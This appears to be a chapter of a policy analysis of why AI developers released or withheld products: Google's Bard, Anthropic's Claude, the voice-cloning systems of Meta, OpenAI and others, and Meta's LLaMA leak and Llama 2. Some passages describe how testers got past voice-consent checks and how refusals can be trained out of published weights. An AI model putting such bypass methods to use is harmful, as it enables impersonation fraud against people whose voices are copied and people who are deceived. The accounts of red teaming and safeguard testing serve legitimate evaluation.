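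By late January, six current and former employees of Google and Meta had described the pressure to reporters, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), and some Meta staff had circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products. Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. Fortune (2023) described the announcement that day as a response to the threat ChatGPT posed to Google's dominance in search.

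Some Google employees thought Bard wasn't ready. At a staff meeting in early March, reported by Fortune (2023), an employee asked why search should be the first big application for a model that was bad at facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, answered that "Bard is not search" but a creative companion, and conceded that Google could not stop people from using it like search. That month, two employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google launched Bard anyway, and other developers later released products despite similar warnings.

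### Whether the danger or the price of waiting had changed

Lemoine had predicted this outcome while ChatGPT still looked like a limited threat. He said in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that if it or another product became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". He based this prediction on competition and did not mention any improvement in the model.

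But Google told the Journal that it had raised LaMDA's safety and accuracy scores over the years, and that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day. Bard was presumably safer than the Meena of 2020. Gradual progress explains why Google could eventually release a chatbot, but not why it did so that winter. In December Pichai and Dean had cited plausible wrong answers as a reason for caution, and in March Elizabeth Reid, a vice president for search, was still comparing language models to a child who makes up an answer. Google also said that it often reassesses its conditions for release and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. By this account, public demand had lowered the standard Bard had to meet.

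In Anthropic's case, outsiders cannot even compare the 2022 version of Claude with the one the company released. Anthropic says it spent the time in between on safety work, which may well have made Claude safer, but *Core views on AI safety* contains no test results for either version.

A better defence of both companies is that withholding a chatbot protected fewer people once ChatGPT was available, since anyone who wanted a machine to write spam could already use OpenAI's. This argument is strong for deliberate misuse but weaker for chatbots' mistakes, because a person who trusts Google and receives wrong medical advice from Bard might never have consulted ChatGPT.

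ChatGPT's release also gave other developers information about the risks. Choi and colleagues' model, in which a firm learns from a competitor that goes first, fits this situation. By March, Google and Anthropic had watched a very popular chatbot for more than three months without seeing a disaster, and they could reasonably have lowered their estimates of the danger. However, Google's managers had changed how much risk they were willing to take back in December, when there was little such experience to learn from.

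Meanwhile, Google now had much more to lose by waiting. Before ChatGPT, releasing a chatbot would mainly have threatened Google's own search business, so delay protected the company's income. Once ChatGPT was out, a competitor could take that income whatever Google did, so concern for search advertising became a reason to release.

Anthropic's costs are harder to judge. Perrigo wrote that the decision to wait likely cost it billions of dollars, but that estimate was made in hindsight. What the decision reveals about Anthropic depends on how much it expected to lose in 2022, when nobody had shown that a chatbot could attract so many users. If Amodei saw a 5% chance of losing $5 billion, for instance, the expected loss was $250 million, still a large sum for a company of 50 people. Anthropic could afford to wait, though, because the cryptocurrency firm FTX had invested $500 million in it. FTX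 went bankrupt the month ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic's need for new money therefore probably grew just as a rival's release removed its stated reason for waiting, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed to its later decision to release a chatbot.

### Fear for one's own name and concern for others

The internalised share in Commey's formula combines a developer's reputation with its conscience. To see what Google's behaviour can reveal, it helps to separate them. A company will wait as long as

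$$W < R + cH$$

where $W$ is what it loses by waiting, $R$ is the damage that release would do to its own reputation, $H$ is the harm to others and $c$ is the weight it gives that harm out of concern for them.

Suppose the loss from waiting before ChatGPT is 10, the risk to reputation is 30 and the harm to others is 100. After ChatGPT, the loss from waiting rises to 60. The risk to reputation falls to 20 because the public has grown used to chatbots that make mistakes, and the harm to others falls to 80 because safeguards are better and substitutes exist.

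| Weight on harm to others ($c$) | Before: 10 against | Decision | After: 60 against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Wait | 20 | Release |
| 0.3 | 60 | Wait | 44 | Release |
| 0.7 | 100 | Wait | 76 | Wait |

With these invented numbers, a company that gives no weight to harm to others and one that gives it a weight of 0.3 both wait and then release. Only a company with a weight above 0.5 would have kept waiting. Google's years of restraint therefore don't show that it cared about anyone else, and its release shows only that any concern it had was too weak to outweigh the new disadvantage of waiting.

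Anthropic's stated reason for holding back its chatbot has a different implication. If the company mainly feared the harm of starting a race, most of that harm no longer counted against release after 30 November, because OpenAI had already started one. Amodei made a similar point when he called the situation "a one-time overhang". Even a company that gave full weight to the harm to others could then release its chatbot. But a second or third strong competitor can make a race faster, and some of the critics Perrigo cites say that Anthropic's frontier models do this. *Core views on AI safety* acknowledged a tension between avoiding acceleration and staying close enough to the frontier to do useful research.

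Anthropic's later conduct weakens the case that it was following a lasting rule. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* contends that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, then abandoned that approach without clearly saying so. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Giving an impression is not the same as making a promise, but because Anthropic later did go first, its earlier restraint does not establish a settled policy.

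CSET's case study of language models counted Anthropic's 2022 delay as an instalment cost, meaning one the company could not recover. Anthropic seems to have recovered some of it. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more because of the decision, and Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy, described the company's central bet as showing that "a safer technology makes more money". The sacrifice could still have been sincere, but a company with Anthropic's customers and recruits could also expect to benefit from it.

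Concern for reputation and concern for users can be told apart when a measure serves one more than the other. Calling Bard an experiment may have warned some users to check its answers, but it did not make the answers more accurate, and according to the employees, managers chose the word so that the public would forgive mistakes. Google's argument from its size fits either motive, because a large company has more reputation to lose than a startup and its errors also reach more people.

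Fear for reputation protects best against vivid harms. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler, and some Google employees thought of Tay when they worried about Meena. In 2022 Microsoft's ethicists and other employees warned that a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, a harm against which fear for reputation gives weaker protection. That fear can also stop a release that threatens hardly anyone. If Lemoine's account is right, Google cancelled a release planned for May 2022 over a dispute about whether LaMDA was sentient, which was awkward for the company but had little to do with whether the chatbot would hurt its users.

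## Voice cloning: Meta's Voicebox, OpenAI's Voice Engine and their competitors

Google and Anthropic opened their chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Companies with voice-cloning software, which copies a person's voice from a short recording and reads out any text in it, were divided over whether to release it. Meta and OpenAI withheld it from the general public for years, while smaller companies sold it to anyone who opened an account. Most of the smaller companies depended on synthetic speech for their income, and the larger ones earned their money elsewhere. Voice cloning therefore shows how companies with different financial stakes treated much the same technology at the same time.

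### How the two systems copy a voice

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023. The model was trained on transcribed recordings of people reading aloud, with at least 70% of each recording blanked out. It learned to fill the gap with speech that matched the transcript and sounded like the remaining audio. To clone a voice, the user puts a clip of the target speaker before an empty stretch and supplies the words for both parts, and Voicebox fills the empty stretch in the speaker's voice. Meta AI said that two seconds of audio were enough.

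Voicebox fills the gap with random noise, then reshapes the noise into speech in a series of steps. Fewer than ten steps can give good results. A smaller model predicts how long each sound should last, and a program called a vocoder turns the output into audio.

*Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues) compares Meta's model with VALL-E, a similar system from Microsoft. Speech-recognition software got 1.9% of Voicebox's words wrong and 5.9% of VALL-E's. Voicebox scored 0.681 and VALL-E 0.580 on an automatic measure of how closely the copied voice matched the original. Human listeners rated Voicebox's likeness to the target speaker at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for real recordings of the same speakers.

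OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. It needs a 15-second sample of the target speaker and a text to read. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model was trained on recordings paired with transcripts and learned to predict the sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text. Like Voicebox, it starts from noise and removes it step by step. Neither system needs extra training for a new speaker, so whoever controls one can copy the voice of almost anybody recorded on a video or an answering machine.

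### What Meta kept back and what it published

Meta published audio samples and a research paper for Voicebox but withheld the model's weights and code, citing the risk of misuse. The Stack contrasted this with Meta's release of its Llama language models to researchers that February.

Voicebox's weights would have been unusually easy to use if Meta had released them. The main network has 330 million parameters, about a fifth as many as GPT-2, and at its fastest setting it produced ten seconds of speech in about a third of a second. A lone fraudster who can't afford the hardware to run the largest open-weight language models could have run Voicebox.

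Le and colleagues' paper nevertheless disclosed the size of the network, the training schedule and the kind of data Meta used, which was more than 50,000 hours of public-domain audiobooks. In a reduced version of the experiment, the similarity score rose with the amount of training speech, from 0.151 with 60 hours to 0.417 with 600, 0.573 with 6,000 and 0.645 with 60,000. An imitator with a tenth of the data could therefore expect to come close to VALL-E's score.

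In October 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere built on Voicebox's method and released F5-TTS, a voice-cloning model trained on the same gap-filling task. Anyone can download its weights. The licence forbids commercial use, but fraudsters have no reason to obey it. Withholding Voicebox therefore delayed an open model of this kind by 16 months at most.

In its announcement, Meta also described a detector for Voicebox's output and called it highly effective, but did not release it. In the paper's tests, the detector distinguished Voicebox's speech from original recordings without error. But it did just as well at distinguishing original recordings from real speech that had been passed through the vocoder, so Le and colleagues concluded that it was probably recognising traces of the vocoder. When they put the real speech through the vocoder too, the detector's accuracy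 fell to 90.7% for clips that Voicebox had generated almost entirely and to 70.4% for clips in which it had generated about 30%, where guessing would score 50%. They attributed part of the drop to a crude way of averaging over each clip, which might be easy to improve. Still, the detector was weakest on real recordings with a few false words inserted, and a forger using a different vocoder might have escaped it.

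Meta loosened these terms a little in its next speech projects. At the end of November 2023 it announced Audiobox, Voicebox's successor, and gave access to selected researchers. It also put a demonstration online in which anyone adding a voice had to read out a phrase that kept changing. At about the same time, Meta let approved applicants download SeamlessExpressive, a translation model that preserves a speaker's vocal style, for non-commercial research. Meta still restricted access to both models, so it had not dropped its concern after the first headlines.

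Meta gave up very little by withholding the weights. It earns its money from advertising and had no voice-cloning product to sell, and it kept most of the scientific credit by publishing the method. Its choice of what to publish is also at least as consistent with protecting its reputation as with protecting fraud victims. If a criminal had used Meta's own weights, reporters would have written about Meta, whereas a copy built from the paper would carry someone else's name. Still, the scientists may have published the method simply because a paper is the normal way to finish a project in their field, and other researchers did need the details to work on detection.

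### OpenAI sold cloned voices but not the choice of speaker

Voice Engine was already a commercial product when OpenAI announced it. From September 2023 it provided ChatGPT's spoken voice, and from November developers could pay to have it read text aloud in six preset voices. OpenAI had made each preset from a 15-second sample by a professional actor. Willison (2024), in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, found this detail surprising. OpenAI was therefore already selling cloned voices, but it did not let customers supply recordings to clone.

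The restriction to preset voices kept scammers from using the model to imitate a victim's daughter, though they could still have it read out a fraudulent script. OpenAI gave up only the extra income that custom voices would have brought, since the same model continued to earn money from the presets. It later also restricted the spoken output of GPT-4o, a newer model, to preset voices.

OpenAI had come close to selling custom voices as well. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI planned to open the feature to 100 developers on 7 March 2024. The developers had to be building something socially beneficial or using the technology innovatively and responsibly. OpenAI had set prices and registered a trademark. It then postponed the launch, and on 29 March it described the technology in a blog post but did not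 invite anyone to sign up.

The planned price suggests that OpenAI could have won customers. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* cited TechCrunch's estimate of about $1 per hour of speech and noted that ElevenLabs, a specialist company, charged $11 a month for 100,000 characters. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is a little under two hours of speech, or roughly $6 an hour. OpenAI has not publicly explained why it changed its mind. In its statement that month, it said the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year", and BGR guessed that OpenAI wanted to avoid controversy before the vote. But the election cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI kept custom voices restricted for another year afterward.

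OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) names the partners that had access to Voice Engine. One firm used it to translate videos in the speaker's own voice, and another used it to give people who cannot speak a less robotic voice. Doctors used it to restore a young patient's voice from a video she had made for school. Partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI added a hidden watermark to the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

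In the same post, OpenAI set two conditions for any broad release of such technology, by itself or anyone else. The service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and keep a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. This advice was free to give, and it protects people against every cloning tool, including those made by OpenAI's competitors. It does more for outsiders than for OpenAI's reputation.

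Little changed for a year and a half. In March 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to let developers bring their own voices, but in May only its partners had access. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, custom voices became available to "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, 21 months after the launch it had cancelled. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) presented them as a way for organisations to give their customer communications a distinctive brand voice. Salama gave safety as the reason for limiting access and told interested companies to contact OpenAI's sales team. Many suppliers sell expensive business software this way, so the limit is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

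The restriction was still in place in autumn 2026. An organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. An approved customer must submit a sample of the voice and a clip of the same person reading a fixed sentence of consent, and OpenAI rejects the request if the two voices don't match. This check meets the first of OpenAI's two conditions. The instructions for customers don't mention the second, a no-go list, though OpenAI could argue that it wanted one only for a broad release, which it has not yet made.

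On 16 October 2026 OpenAI opened one kind of custom voice to all developers. They can now describe a voice in words, such as a warm adult voice with a medium pitch, and the system generates one to match. This requires no consent recording because it doesn't copy a speaker. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person, and a written description is a poor way to reproduce a particular person's voice. The company again released the part of the technology that is hard to use for impersonation and still requires a check for access to the rest.

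### Companies that sold cloning to anyone

Startups were already selling voice cloning to the public when OpenAI announced Voice Engine (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six leading services. Its testers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, as a fraudster might with a clip from social media.

ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the tester to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Resemble AI asked for a live recording instead of an uploaded file, but it accepted existing audio that the testers played from a computer. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement. NBC Miami described this as somewhat effective, because a fraudster would find the statement hard to fake without first cloning the voice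 on another service. But IT Brew reported that the testers thought this check was easy to bypass too.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The test covered only the checks companies make before creating a clone. A company with weak initial checks might still catch abuse later by monitoring accounts. ElevenLabs, for example, had a partnership with the detection firm Reality Defender, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. But later detection does little for a family that has already sent money to a scammer.

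| Company and date | Main business | Who could clone a voice from a recording | Check on the speaker's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Advertising | Nobody outside the company | – |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Software and cloud computing | Nobody outside the company | – |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Chatbot and access to models | Selected partners | Duty in the contract |
| OpenAI, since December 2025 | Chatbot and access to models | Eligible customers | Recorded statement that must match the sample |
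| Descript, 2025 | Audio and video editing | The public | Recorded statement |
| Resemble AI, 2025 | Synthetic speech | The public | Live recording |
| ElevenLabs, PlayHT and Lovo, 2025 | Synthetic speech | The public | Tick box |
| Speechify, 2025 | Software that reads text aloud | The public | Tick box |
| xAI, 2026 | Chatbot and access to models | Users of its developer console | Live passphrase that must match the sample |

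Microsoft is in the table because it withheld VALL-E for the same stated reason as Meta (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Up to 2025, the three companies with large businesses outside voice cloning did not let the public clone voices, while the specialists did. Of the six services Consumer Reports tested, the one with the best check was the only one that offered cloning as a feature of an editing program. This is what we would expect from the incentives, though one company is too few to prove anything.

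A company that requires a consent check loses the customers who give up when they reach it. Suppose a cloning service has a million subscribers who each pay $60 a year, and a live check would drive away 3% of them. The company would lose $1.8 million a year in revenue. If the check prevented $20 million of fraud a year, it would be well worth having for society, but the company would have a financial reason to add it only if it bore at least 9% of the fraud losses. A company that sells cloning as one feature among many would lose fewer customers over the check, so its threshold would be lower.

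### Harm to people who never used the software

Voice impersonation hurts both the person whose voice is copied and the person who is deceived, neither of whom has a contract with the developer. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice, and the authorities opened an investigation. OpenAI cancelled its March launch within weeks, though nothing on record shows that the calls were the reason. In 2025, Consumer Reports delivered a petition from more than 75,000 people asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to act against companies whose voice-cloning products enable scams. In Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, one of the group's analysts called such scams a possible threat to national security and mentioned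 the impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

The amount of money lost is much harder to establish. Consumer Federation of America (2026) quotes the FTC's figure of $3.5 billion for Americans' reported losses to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times the amount for 2020. This covers every kind of impersonation, including by email and text message. If cloned voices played a part in 5% of the losses, the damage would be $175 million a year, and at 0.5% it would be $17.5 million. We can't tell which is closer from the total or from the rise since 2020, since such fraud can grow for many other reasons.

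People who investigate such crimes believe cloning has made them worse. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, told Axios (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025) that impostors had long posed as relatives, but that the pace of the calls and the believability of the voices had "fundamentally changed". Pindrop profits from fear of these scams, so his remark is weak evidence of the problem's size, though the company also hears more fake calls than most.

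Sellers had faced little liability for this harm. Consumer Reports argued in 2025 that products with minimal safeguards might already break consumer-protection law. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America filed a complaint against Speechify for relying on a tick box to confirm consent. It alleges that the company violated the federal law against unfair and deceptive practices and state laws on digital forgery. Companies are unlikely to have to pay damages for now, but if the complaint succeeds, Speechify's competitors will have a new reason to verify consent.

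### Whether different stakes explain the different choices

Meta and OpenAI may have withheld their voice models, while ElevenLabs released its own, because they depended less on selling voices. Synthetic voices were ElevenLabs' business, and withholding the best ones would have left it with little to sell. OpenAI lost some sales but kept the rest of its business. The large companies also had more to lose from a scandal, which alone could explain the difference.

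Under the condition given for Google's chatbot, a company withholds a product as long as it would lose less by waiting than the expected damage to its reputation plus the weighted harm to others. Suppose that releasing a voice-cloning product would earn 20 for either of two companies, one worth 10,000 and the other worth 400. The release has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that would wipe out 5% of the company's value, so the expected damage is 50 for the large company and 2 for the small one. The large company withholds the product even if it gives no weight to the harm to others. If that expected harm is 100, the small company withholds the product only if it gives the harm a weight of more than 0.18.

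Two companies that care equally about preventing harm can make opposite choices if one has more to lose from bad publicity. OpenAI was in that position in early 2024. A fake speech by a candidate would have been a much bigger story if ChatGPT's maker had supplied the voice, and the company was already defending a copyright suit by The New York Times. In this case, a large company's fear for its reputation protected outsiders, but only because voice fraud is vivid and easy to understand.

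Differences in quality might also explain the companies' decisions, since a company with a much better cloner would have more reason for caution. Nobody published a test directly comparing Voicebox, Voice Engine and ElevenLabs. Meta compared Voicebox with VALL-E and with YourTTS, an older academic system. It acknowledged that it had trained Voicebox only on recordings of people reading books aloud, and that the model could not copy a voice from one source and the emotion from another. The length of the sample also matters, because two seconds of speech are easier to obtain from a private person than 15, or than the minute that some services require. But a criminal only needs a voice good enough to fool a worried parent on the telephone, and the products on sale could already do that, so a better model would increase realism much more than harm.

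Better safeguards also do not explain why the specialists could responsibly sell what OpenAI withheld. The four services with a tick box had weaker checks than those OpenAI already imposed on its handful of partners. OpenAI was the most careful about access and had the strictest rules, while the companies that sold to everybody mostly had the loosest. If safety had been the main influence on both decisions, one would expect the companies with the widest access to have the strongest checks.

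By 2026, companies with broadly similar businesses were controlling voice cloning in different ways. In May, xAI, which like OpenAI sells a chatbot and access to its models, let users of its developer console clone a voice from about a minute of speech. According to The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature*, the user first reads out a passphrase, and the system then checks that the same person is speaking in both recordings. The French developer Mistral, which also sells general-purpose models, offers cloning too. Mistral's *Voices* forbids users to clone anyone without explicit consent and disclaims all liability if they do. OpenAI picks its customers, xAI checks the speaker and Mistral's published policy puts the responsibility on the user. The kind of business a company runs evidently explains only part of these differences, and its managers' attitudes may explain some of the rest.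 Cloning had also become an ordinary feature that customers expected, so both the reward for offering it and the scandal of doing so had changed since 2024.

### How much protection the withholding gave

OpenAI's decision to postpone its launch did little to stop determined fraudsters, who could clone a voice on another website by ticking a box. The delay may have mattered more for casual misuse. ChatGPT had an enormous number of users who had never looked for a cloning tool, and BGR's writer worried about ordinary people who might think it funny to fake a friend's voice, as well as about criminals. OpenAI's low planned price would also have made large-scale abuse cheaper, though the company would have had a fair chance of noticing it with only 100 approved developers at first.

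Withholding Voice Engine also deprived patients who had lost their voices of little, because those outside OpenAI's pilot projects could use other services. By 2024, OpenAI's decision probably neither helped nor harmed outsiders much. Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox in June 2023 is more likely to have prevented some harm, because open models of comparable quality were harder to find then.

Unlike Google and Anthropic in the earlier cases, OpenAI kept withholding its model after competitors had released theirs. This should count in its favour, but only modestly, because no voice startup was threatening OpenAI's main product, so waiting never hurt it as much as it hurt Google after ChatGPT. When companies began to build customer-service agents that talk, OpenAI's business customers wanted custom voices, and it began to sell them with a consent check that most of the specialist voice companies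 had not required.

OpenAI's consent check depends on what other companies do. It compares the voice in the consent statement with the voice in the sample, and a fraudster can produce the statement in the victim's voice using a service that only asks users to tick a box confirming consent. The method NBC Miami described for defeating Descript's check might also work here. xAI, which requires live speech, says its procedure makes it impossible to clone someone else's voice. But Resemble AI also required live speech, and Consumer Reports testers got past its check by playing audio through a computer's loudspeaker. A careful company can detect some fake statements, for instance by looking for another service's watermark, but it can't make consent statements as reliable as they would be if no other service produced fakes.

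## Meta's Llama: the 2023 leak, open release and the turn to closed models

In February 2023, four months before it withheld Voicebox, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA language model. Within about a week, anyone could get them from file-sharing networks. Meta published later generations for almost anyone to use, kept its first Muse model closed in April 2026, and by that October was publishing some models and selling access to others. Meta tried most forms of release in under four years, so we can compare its caution with both its models' abilities and its commercial position.

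### How the weights got out

Meta's caution over LLaMA began with Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts that the company opened to everyone in November 2022. Galactica cited nonexistent research papers, including on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days of criticism, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024). When someone asked why researchers had to apply for LLaMA, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the last time "people threw vitriol at our face". His answer was about how the public had treated Meta, so the company probably restricted access more to protect its reputation than because of what it thought LLaMA could do.

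Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. It considered applications for access case by case and offered no commercial licence. Successful applicants received the model files themselves, rather than access to a copy on Meta's servers. CyberScoop reported that somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan on 3 March. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to the project's code page.

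A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company shared such models so that researchers could help evaluate them. Meta also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files, but these could not remove the copies people already had. Nick Clegg, who was Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to restrict access to LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

### The senators' letter and the replies

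On 6 June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (full text in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Their main charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before releasing LLaMA, although it should have known that the model would spread. They based this on what Meta had published, which described little testing beyond technical measurements of bias and much less than OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4. The senators presumably wrote "appears" because Meta might have done more in private.

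The senators also compared how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded to a request for a note in which someone's son begs for money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The senators conceded that open access lets more people find and fix a model's weaknesses and can keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they argued that a developer can correct a centralised model after discovering abuse, whereas criminals can keep using a published one unchanged.

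In the letter, the senators asked Meta nine questions, with answers due by 15 June, including how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead, and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to publish. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told staff that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report by The Information that Meta was preparing the next version for commercial use.

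Several experts thought the senators were exaggerating the danger. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and that its release did not pose an unacceptable risk. He added that the release had made little difference to the spread of such models, because an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had just published a better one, Falcon.

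The point about Falcon is weaker than it looks, because Falcon was new in June and could not have replaced LLaMA in March. It was also probably no better. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the next generation, reports that the largest LLaMA beat the 40-billion-parameter Falcon in all eight categories. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, LLaMA scored 63.4 and Falcon 55.4. Meta ran these tests itself, but it had little reason to favor a model it was about to replace. Without the leak, the public might have waited at least three months for something comparable.

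Vipul Ved Prakash doubted that the wait would have protected anyone from spam, because spammers had much cheaper ways to write it. His company, Together, was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, so he had a stake in the argument, but he had also helped create a widely used anti-spam system.

### What a leak can show about a developer

Meta did not decide to put LLaMA on 4chan, so the leak is weak evidence of what the company wanted. The choices Meta made that affected how easily the model could leak are better evidence, because it could have chosen otherwise.

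Giving a model's weights to many people makes a leak likely even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If 100 people receive the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of passing them on, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. With 500 recipients, the chance is 92%. A company that approves hundreds of applicants should expect its gated release to become an open one. Hosted access would have prevented this kind of leak, but Meta would have had to run the service, and some kinds of research would not have been possible.

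How much a developer will pay to prevent a leak depends on what a leak would cost it. If protection lowers the chance of a leak from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the developer gains

$$(p_0 - p_1)(L + \chi J)$$

where $L$ is its own loss from a leak, $J$ is the harm to others and $\chi$ is the internalised share. Suppose that protection would lower the chance from 90% to 10%, that a leak would do harm of 100 and that the developer feels a tenth of it. For a company that sells access and would lose 500 in revenue, protection is worth 408. For a company that sells no access and loses nothing, it is worth 8. If that second company felt all of the harm, protection would be worth 80 to it.

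OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to guard GPT-4's weights, and any safety benefit to outsiders was a by-product. Meta earned nothing from LLaMA, so it had little to lose from a leak, and its light protection of the model is what one would expect. That suggests Meta did not give much weight to the harm a leak could do to others, but a company that sincerely thought LLaMA harmless would have behaved the same way.

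137 days after the leak, Meta published its next model for anyone to download. If Meta had regretted the leak, it would have kept that model on its own servers, or at least chosen its recipients more carefully. LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model had surprised Meta's leaders and that people had urged them to open it officially, so the leak had in effect served as a free market test.

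This does not prove that Meta wanted the leak, because it could have regretted losing LLaMA and still concluded that withholding a somewhat better model would protect few people once the first was widely available. But the new release also added a version trained for conversation and permission for commercial use, both of which would attract many more users. Meta would not have needed to add either if it had only been giving up on secrecy.

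### Llama 2 and its safety case

Meta's leaders debated in weekly calls whether to release Llama 2. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's research laboratory, argued that openness would improve the model faster and more cheaply. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something it had given away, and what would happen legally if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg decided to release it, and LeCun recalled him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and most commercial use.

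This time Meta published a long account of its safety work. Touvron and colleagues describe training the chat version in three stages. First, annotators wrote dangerous requests and safe replies for the model to imitate. Next, annotators chose the safest of several replies. The team trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the chat model to write replies that the second model rated highly. Finally, the team had the chat model answer risky requests with an added instruction to be responsible, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction.

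More than 350 people then tried to make the model misbehave, an exercise known as red teaming. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. For the smallest version, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

Meta also had people judge several models' answers to about 2,000 hostile requests. The Llama 2 chat models broke the safety rules about as often as ChatGPT or less often, though Touvron and colleagues warned that the rules probably favoured their models. They also printed an example in which an early version wrote a scam email asking for $10,000 and the final version refused to. The senators had complained about nearly the same behaviour six weeks earlier.

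These tests would have been good evidence for a hosted chatbot, but they are much less useful for published weights, because anyone with the files can train the refusals away. An attacker did not even have to do that, since Meta also published the models as they were before safety training and advised users to be particularly cautious with them. The risk of an open release depends on how much the model can help a determined person once it no longer refuses. Touvron and colleagues addressed this in little more than a sentence, saying that they had tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings were "marginal" and had been mitigated.

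That was probably true. Llama 2's largest version scored 29.9 on a standard programming test and GPT-4 scored 67.0, so someone who wanted help with malware could pay for a better model, if they could get past its safeguards. But Meta gave no figures for the weapons tests, so outsiders had to trust its account.

Meta trained a version with 34 billion parameters but delayed its release because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". It released a smaller version with 13 billion parameters and a more capable one with 70 billion on the same day. Most users could choose one of those instead, so the delay did Meta little harm, protected hardly anyone and is weak evidence of restraint. It also suggests that Meta set the launch date first and fitted the testing into the time available.

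### Meta's business case for openness

Zuckerberg explained to investors in early 2024 why Meta gave away a product that cost so much to build. He said, in remarks that VentureBeat quoted, that outside developers would make Llama cheaper to run, and that if it became an industry standard, Meta could more easily build other people's improvements into its products. He also said that openness would help with hiring, because researchers like open work, and that Meta would keep its main advantages because its data and products were its own.

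He also said that open software is typically safer because people constantly scrutinize it. There is a good case for this with ordinary software, because when someone finds a flaw, developers can release a fix for users to install. Scrutiny of published weights can improve the next model, but anyone who wants the flawed version can keep it.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, having long resented the rules that Apple and Google impose on Meta's apps. Patrick Wendell of Databricks, a data company that offered Llama to its customers, told Goldman that Zuckerberg did not want one or two firms to control access to AI and could prevent this by giving the technology away.

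The Llama 2 licence fits this account. It prohibited illegal uses, but a fraudster could ignore that. The commercially significant restriction applied to companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and Goldman says it was primarily meant to deter Meta's big competitors. Large companies have lawyers and obey licences, so the licence gave Meta far more control over competitors' use of the model than over misuse.

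Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, doubted the business case, telling Goldman that the policy was "hard to justify" economically. If he was right, either Meta's leaders had misjudged their interests or they valued openness for its own sake. LeCun had asked about publishing Meta's work before he agreed to join in 2013, so a belief in openness may well have played a part. But Zuckerberg made clear that he was not acting out of charity.

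### Recorded harms and benefits

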